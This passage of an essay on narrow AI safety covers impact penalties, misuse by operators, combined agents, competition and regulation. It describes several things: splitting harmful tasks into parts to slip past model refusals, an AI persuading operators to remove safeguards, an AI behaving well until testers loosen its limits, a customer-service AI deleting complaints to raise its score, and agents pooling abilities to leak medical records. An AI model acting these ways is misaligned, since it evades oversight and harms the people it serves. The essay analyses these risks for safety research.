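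This objection to narrow AI may not apply to a sufficiently limited system, because Yudkowsky made an exception for genies that "aren't very powerful or intelligent". In a note added in 2024, he also explained that the essay is about how much information an AI's goal has to contain, not what an AI could understand or predict. Wider knowledge prevents harm only when something in the system acts on it, so an AI might know that the user wants the mother alive and still blow up the building if its score counts only distance.

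In comments on Arbital, Paul Christiano doubted that an AI could follow an instruction such as "do no harm" without predicting what its user would call harm. Yudkowsky replied that an AI could plausibly make a burrito with few side effects even if it could not predict what people would think of how AI burrito-making affects society in the long term. He expected "try not to affect things needlessly, and report any large effects" to be much easier to specify or learn than the whole of human value.

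Arbital's *Low impact* develops this idea. Which changes are bad is a complicated question about values, but "change as little as possible" might have a simple core. One version compares the outcome of a plan $\pi_k$ with the outcome $\pi_0$ of doing nothing, and subtracts a penalty in proportion to the expected distance between them:

$$\text{penalty} \propto \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert (o \mid \pi_0) - (o \mid \pi_k) \rVert\,\right].$$

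A penalty on an AI's impact also penalizes changes that are the point of the task. If an AI cures cancer, fewer people die, and it could reduce this "impact" by killing others to keep the death rate constant. Designers could exempt the consequences of success from the penalty, but if an AI painted a car with self-replicating machines, the exemption could also cover everything the machines went on to do. People can easily tell welcome consequences from unwelcome ones, but they use their values to do it, and the penalty was supposed to work without those values.

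Existing measures of impact have similar problems. *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization* notes that the evidence for one method came from only a few small environments, and that the method did not distinguish good effects from bad ones.

Christiano proposed learning the distinction from people's judgements. In comments on *Low impact*, he argued that an AI which can recognize a big change can also learn how often people consider big changes important. If people consider 1% of them important, the AI can treat each one as having a 1% chance of mattering and behave at least as cautiously as an AI with a built-in measure of impact. Yudkowsky worried that such an AI would flag far too much. Ten reviewers who each make 4 detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day can look at 440 items, so they would miss a catastrophe that the AI ranked 1,000th. He also wanted designers to understand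 what the AI had learned, so they could predict how it would treat options that appeared later.

If Yudkowsky is right, low impact reduces how much an AI has to know about values, but the AI still needs facts about the world. The impact penalty compares the outcomes the AI predicts, so an AI with no model of the atmosphere would predict the same ozone layer with or without CFCs and receive no penalty for damaging it. Designers could partly fix this by having the AI count any large release of a long-lasting substance as an impact, whatever its effects. That rule would have flagged CFCs without any knowledge of ozone, but it would also have flagged many harmless gases.

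### When ignorance protects and when it endangers

An AI's ignorance protects people best against harms that require precise knowledge. If one message in a billion would persuade an operator to remove a safeguard, an AI that sends a thousand messages without knowing anything about the operator has about a one-in-a-million chance of sending one that works. The protection weakens if the AI gets feedback on which messages work, because it can then improve them by trial and error. For example, a recommendation system that keeps whatever earns the most clicks can learn to exploit people's weaknesses without a theory of psychology.

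An AI's ignorance is dangerous when a harm is easy to cause by accident and takes knowledge to avoid. Poisoning a river or damaging the ozone layer takes no skill, only a large enough quantity of a substance with a fairly common harmful property. The danger is greatest when the harm is slow to appear and hard to reverse, because people then cannot make up for the AI's ignorance by watching the results and correcting mistakes.

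Both considerations apply to models of people. An AI with no information about human bodies could fill a room with a gas that suffocates everyone in it, while one with detailed psychological information could persuade people not to stop it. Designers might therefore include facts about what injures people and exclude facts about what persuades them, as Arbital's approved classes of models would allow. But the AI might still miss the harm in a transit plan that cut a neighbourhood off from its shops and schools, because the plan would injure nobody. The people reviewing the plan would have to catch that harm themselves.

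## Risks from use, combination, competition and later widening

Risks removed by narrowing a system's search can return even if the system stays within its limits, which matters for the fifth premise. Users choose the system's tasks, and it may work alongside systems with different limits. Its owners compete with companies that restrict their AI less, and they may loosen the limits later. Competition also tests the fourth premise, that a narrower search still finds solutions worth having.

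### People who choose the tasks

People choose the tasks for a task-directed AI. Arbital calls this a *moral hazard* because the power it gives them may tempt them to misuse the system for as long as they control it. A sovereign, which acts without orders, creates the same hazard mainly during its development, when its builders may not yet have unusual power over anyone.

If an organization with such a system has a 1% chance each year of seriously misusing it, the chance over ten years is about 10%. If ten organizations each have one and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one misuses it over the same period is about 63%. Narrowing the system limits the harm that a single bad order can do, but if narrowness makes the system seem safe enough to sell widely, more people will be able to give it bad orders.

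*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) points out that someone who wants a new chemical weapon today has to find a team of chemists and persuade them to do something plainly illegal. An obedient chemistry AI would remove that obstacle. Aguirre thinks improved versions of current safeguards may be enough to prevent such misuse, as long as companies control access to their systems. He would still put an expert virology AI in a stricter regulatory tier, even if it were narrow and took no actions of its own.

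A domain limit can also make an AI less able to refuse a harmful order, because the AI may not know enough to recognize the order's purpose. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) cite an experiment in which language models refused 88–96% of harmful tasks. When the experimenters split the tasks into harmless-looking parts and gave each part to a separate session, the models refused only 5.5–17%. Like a model given only one part, a narrow system often lacks information about the whole task.

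Moving risk from the AI's search to its users can still be worthwhile. Few people want a catastrophe, whereas a search might select a catastrophic option simply because it scored well. Societies also have long-established laws and institutions for dealing with people who misuse tools. The move is less worthwhile when a single user could do irreversible harm.

### When the answer itself is dangerous

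An AI that only writes mathematics has few ways to affect the world directly, but people can act on what it writes. In November 2026, Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography. A lattice is a regular grid of points, often in hundreds of dimensions. Some problems about lattices, such as finding the grid point nearest to a given position, appear too hard even for quantum computers, and several new encryption standards rely on that difficulty.

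Otto (2026) says in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the results came from unreleased Claude models. Claude is a general-purpose system, so the case doesn't show what a purely mathematical AI would have found. But a published attack is equally useful to an attacker whichever kind of system found it.

The main result is a quantum algorithm for attacking module lattices, whose extra algebraic structure makes encryption more efficient. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group, gives the algorithm's running time as $n^{O(\log n)}$, where $n$ is the size of each structured component and the number of components is fixed. If we ignore the constants and take the exponent to be $\log_2 n$, doubling $n$ from 256 to 512 raises the number of steps from $2^{64}$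 to $2^{81}$. An attack that takes $2^n$ steps would go from $2^{256}$ to $2^{512}$. Enlarging the components therefore adds much less security than cryptographers had believed.

The constants matter a lot in practice. CIRG estimated that breaking even the smallest versions of the current standards this way would take far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations, which is much more than older attacks need, and those are already impractical. Other results in the collection strengthened the case for lattices without the extra structure. CIRG expected the attack to improve and advised people to keep adopting the new standards, choose the highest security level they can support, and design systems so that the encryption can be replaced quickly. The US standards agency, NIST (2026), remained confident in its standards and urged organizations to adopt them faster.

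Days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses, unrelated to the lattice results, in some of the older cryptography that protects the internet. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that US officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Ma (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that the companies restricted access to their cryptographic research. This restriction limits the use of the results rather than the search.

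The maxim "don't run the search" fits these cases poorly. An AI that never looks for a way to deceive its operators won't carry out such a plan, but a weakness in a cipher exists whether or not a particular AI looks for it. Anthropic and OpenAI noted that American companies are not the only ones doing research, so if they had kept their models out of cryptography, someone else might have found the weaknesses first. Instead, they reported the weaknesses to the government and moved up their plans to replace their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027. The argument for searching is weaker when nobody else is close to the discovery, because the search then creates a secret that could leak.

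### Broad ability from narrow services

If each narrow system can do only part of a job, people will want to combine several. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, has argued that such combinations could provide superintelligent abilities without a single broad agent.

*MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015; MDL means "minimum description length") proposed building specialists from an almost empty learner, which avoids having to remove knowledge from a system that already has it. The plan assumes that people have an AI that can improve other AIs and ask it for the smallest system that can still learn well. Vocabulary, history and most scientific facts take up space, and a good learner can acquire them later, so the shrinking process should leave them out. People then teach separate copies one speciality each and record what they taught. After each task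 they can restore a specialist to its saved state so that it doesn't accumulate information from its work.

Drexler's main example is an engineering service. One component discusses the requirements with the user in words and sketches, and another turns them into a physical specification. Others propose designs and test them in simulation. Only the component that talks to the user needs to know a human language, and it plays no part in the engineering. The structure of the service therefore limits each component's domain, although Drexler acknowledges that in some subjects it may be extremely hard to judge what a specialist could infer from the facts it receives.

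Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) developed the idea into comprehensive AI services, where general intelligence is the ability to develop new services as people need them, including services that do AI research. He also argues that a system with a bounded task can still have broad knowledge of the world, and that a translation service, for example, may work better if it knows a lot. Broad knowledge makes the services easier to build and more useful, but it removes some of the protection of a domain limit, since it lets a planner combine subjects in unexpected ways.

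Drexler himself lists several risks. Some of the services would build new AI systems, so someone could use them to build a dangerous agent. Other services could be addictive, pleasing the people they harm. He also warns that connected services might begin to behave like an agent that nobody intended to build, and says that ways to avoid this need further study.

### Safe parts and an unsafe whole

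In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that general intelligence may first appear in a group of limited agents, which they call a patchwork AGI. Their example is a group that produces a financial report none of its agents could produce alone. One agent divides up the work, another finds news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes code to analyse the trends.

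Combining systems can create many more options than the systems have separately, as with the oracles whose short messages could form dangerous pairs. If ten agents have ten possible actions each, designers who check each agent separately consider 100 actions, but the agents together can carry out ten billion combinations.

The extra combinations matter only if some of them are harmful in a way that the individual actions are not. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a minimal case in which a forbidden result requires two abilities. An agent with only one of them can't reach the result, but two agents that each have a different one can reach it together. For example, one agent might be able to read medical records but not send email, while another can send email but not open the records. If the first can pass text to the second, together they can leak the records.

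Suppose that a group of agents has 20 abilities, all harmless alone, and that each pair of abilities has an independent 1% chance of being dangerous. There are 190 pairs, so the chance that at least one is dangerous is 85%. If designers split the agents into four teams with five different abilities each and prevent the teams from communicating, only 40 pairs can still be combined, and the chance falls to 33%. Limiting which agents can communicate therefore narrows the combined system, even though every agent keeps all its abilities.

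Spera examined 900 records of AI systems using several tools and found that 42.6% contained a step that needed more than one ability at once. This shows that such combinations are common but not that they are dangerous. Spera also describes an efficient way to calculate everything that a set of abilities can reach, but it requires a complete list of the rules by which abilities combine, which designers don't have in a rich domain.

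Franco and Gershenson cite more direct evidence. In an experiment by Jones and colleagues, combinations of language models produced code with security flaws in 43% of trials, compared with 3% for single models.

Franco and Gershenson consider agents that can run any program on a computer, and prove that no algorithm can predict, for every such agent, whether it will run a dangerous program. Suppose an agent runs some program $p$ and, if $p$ ever finishes, runs a dangerous program $q$. Predicting whether this agent is safe means predicting whether $p$ will finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs. If memory and running time are limited, an algorithm can always find the answer, but it may take far too long. This is a worst-case result, and designers can choose agents whose behaviour is easier to predict. Still, it suggests that adding one very general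 tool can undo much of the benefit of narrowing the rest of a system.

The danger of combining systems may depend on who combines them. Aguirre favours systems built from limited parts, arranged so that people can monitor each part and keep control of the whole. Tomašev and colleagues agree that developers who deliberately assemble a system can build in safeguards. They worry more about agents with different owners that find each other through shared communication standards. The group might become generally capable before anyone noticed, and a better program for coordinating the agents could suddenly increase its abilities.

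Tomašev and colleagues propose that such agents work in controlled markets, cut off from the open internet and real financial systems. The agents would get outside data through approved channels, and people would check their outputs before they affected the outside world. They don't expect any one safeguard to be enough. These barriers would remove some of the reasons to connect the agents, so owners would be tempted to open the barriers.

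### Whether narrow systems can compete

In the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argued that AIs that act will outcompete AIs that only advise people. Waiting for a person to approve each step slows a system down, so customers who need speed will stop requiring approval. An agent can also become better at thinking, because it can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how to use its computing time. On this view, limiting a system's actions also makes its answers worse.

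In comments on Arbital, Paul Christiano wrote that having to consult people would put a task-directed AI at "an incredible disadvantage" compared with his variant, which predicts their answers. The human effort could also multiply. If a decision needs ten answers from people, who each consult an AI that needs ten more answers, and so on, the third level alone requires 1,000 answers. Yudkowsky replied that he did not expect a task-directed AI to be at a computational disadvantage to a sovereign. They were comparing the task-directed AI with different systems, so both could be right.

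Aguirre argues that people might lose "surprisingly little" by avoiding AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. His evidence includes AlphaFold, which he says used about one hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4. He accepts that some medical advances would take longer and considers this a real loss. He also notes that a narrow job may require broad knowledge. Driving, for example, involves rare situations that have little to do with ordinary traffic.

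Some narrow systems may stay in use because they cost less, even if general ones are better. Tomašev and colleagues point out that businesses already choose cheaper models that are good enough for a task, and that specialized models may remain slightly cheaper even if the best general models fall in price. Drexler argues that competition gives people little reason to hand their strategic decisions to AI. If he is right, people could automate most of the work and still choose its direction.

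Recent evidence suggests that how much usefulness a system loses by being narrowed depends on what the limit removes. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues filtered out dangerous biology without measurably reducing performance in other subjects, so most customers would have no reason to object. Customers might object to hiding tests, which made Zhong and colleagues' coding models less useful for ordinary work. The lattice results are some evidence for general systems, because general models did original work in a highly specialized field, but no narrow system worked on the same problems with the same resources to allow a direct comparison.

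If customers leave a restricted system for a riskier one, the restriction can raise total risk. Suppose that a careful company does 100 jobs with an unrestricted system, at 1 unit of risk per job. Restricting the system cuts this to 0.2 units, but a careless rival's system carries 3 units. If $x$ jobs move to the rival, the total risk is

$$0.2(100-x)+3x = 20+2.8x.$$

If no customers leave, the restriction cuts total risk from 100 to 20. If 29 jobs move to the rival, the total is slightly over 100, so losing fewer than a third of its customers would cancel the company's whole contribution to safety. This threshold depends on how much riskier the rival's system is. If that system carried only 1 unit of risk per job, the restriction would reduce total risk unless every customer left.

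### Making broad systems more expensive

Aguirre proposes to address competition by changing the rules for all developers. He argues that the gravest risks come from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Developers of such systems would face strict liability, meaning they would have to pay for harm even if nobody could show they had been careless. Every company responsible for a system could be liable. Developers could avoid strict liability by showing that their system was weak, narrow or passive, or that they could reliably control it. This would give narrow systems a commercial advantage to weigh against their disadvantages.

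He would add licences with stricter requirements for more capable systems, along with limits on computation. The limits would start at $10^{27}$ total operations for training and running a model, and $10^{20}$ operations per second while it runs. No system had used $10^{27}$ operations when he wrote. He considers the limits enforceable because only a few companies make the necessary chips. But a national ban would probably push development elsewhere, so he thinks at least the United States and China would have to agree.

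The proposal has weaknesses that Aguirre partly acknowledges. Improving one of the three properties tends to improve the others, and it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that people can't easily make autonomous. A fixed limit on computation also restricts developers less as methods improve. Aguirre cites a finding that the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If that rate applied to general AI, after five years a developer could do with $10^{27}$ operations what used to take almost $10^{29}$. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, and Aguirre expects that computation will eventually become a less useful measure.

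A passive general model and a narrow autonomous program could each qualify for lighter rules but might have all three properties when combined. Aguirre's limit on operations per second would apply to connected networks as a single system, which helps if regulators can tell which networks are connected. Identifying those connections would be much harder when many agents with different owners work together.

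### When a tested system gains options

Yudkowsky used the term *context disaster* for an AI that behaves well during development and then causes a catastrophe in a later setting where it has more options or more intelligence. Let $\Pi_1$ be the option space during testing and $\Pi_2$ the larger one in later use. If $w(\Pi)$ is the highest-scoring option in $\Pi$, and doing nothing has a value of 0, a context disaster means that

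$$V(w(\Pi_1)) > 0 \quad \text{but} \quad V(w(\Pi_2)) \ll 0.$$

Giving an AI more options can change which action scores best, even if the scoring rule stays the same. Imagine a customer-service AI whose score rises as the number of open complaints falls. While it can only answer questions and issue refunds, the best way to raise its score is to solve people's problems. If its owner later lets it edit the complaints database, deleting complaints raises the score more effectively. Tests run before the change were accurate, but they covered only the smaller set of options.

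A long record of success does not show that a system will remain safe when it gains new options. If a system passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, its owner can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 similar tasks. That calculation assumes that later tasks resemble the tests and that the system still has the same options. Adding one tool to a system with ten doubles the number of possible sets of tools from 1,024 to 2,048. The old tests cover none of the new sets, though most of them may be harmless.

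Owners may widen a system without realizing it, as with the open internet connection in Anthropic's security exercises. Combining agents can have the same effect, because each agent can then indirectly use the others' capabilities.

An AI that models its testers could also deliberately behave well until they loosen its limits. Keeping detailed information about people out of its planner should make this less likely, which favours a domain limit. Leaving out that information would not prevent the customer-service failure, which requires no deception.

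The most direct remedy is to retest a system before release whenever it gains new options, as if it were a new system. An allowlist makes this easier because it blocks new options by default. Starting with a narrow system can then be useful, because people find some of its faults while the possible damage is small. It becomes dangerous if they treat a good record under tight limits as a reason to remove those limits. Commercial pressure makes this likely, since each extra permission may be valuable and seem too minor to justify another round of tests.

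### When risk falls and when it moves

| Route | Total risk falls when | Risk mostly moves when |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Even the worst permitted order does little harm | Users can do the same harm by acting on narrow answers |
| Dangerous knowledge | Nobody else is likely to find it soon | Rivals find it first and defenders lose time |
| Combination | Someone controls which systems can work together | Systems with different owners pool their abilities freely |
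| Competition | Most customers accept the limits, or rivals face them too | Many customers switch to riskier systems |
| Later widening | New options stay blocked until fresh tests | Owners rely on tests of the narrower system |
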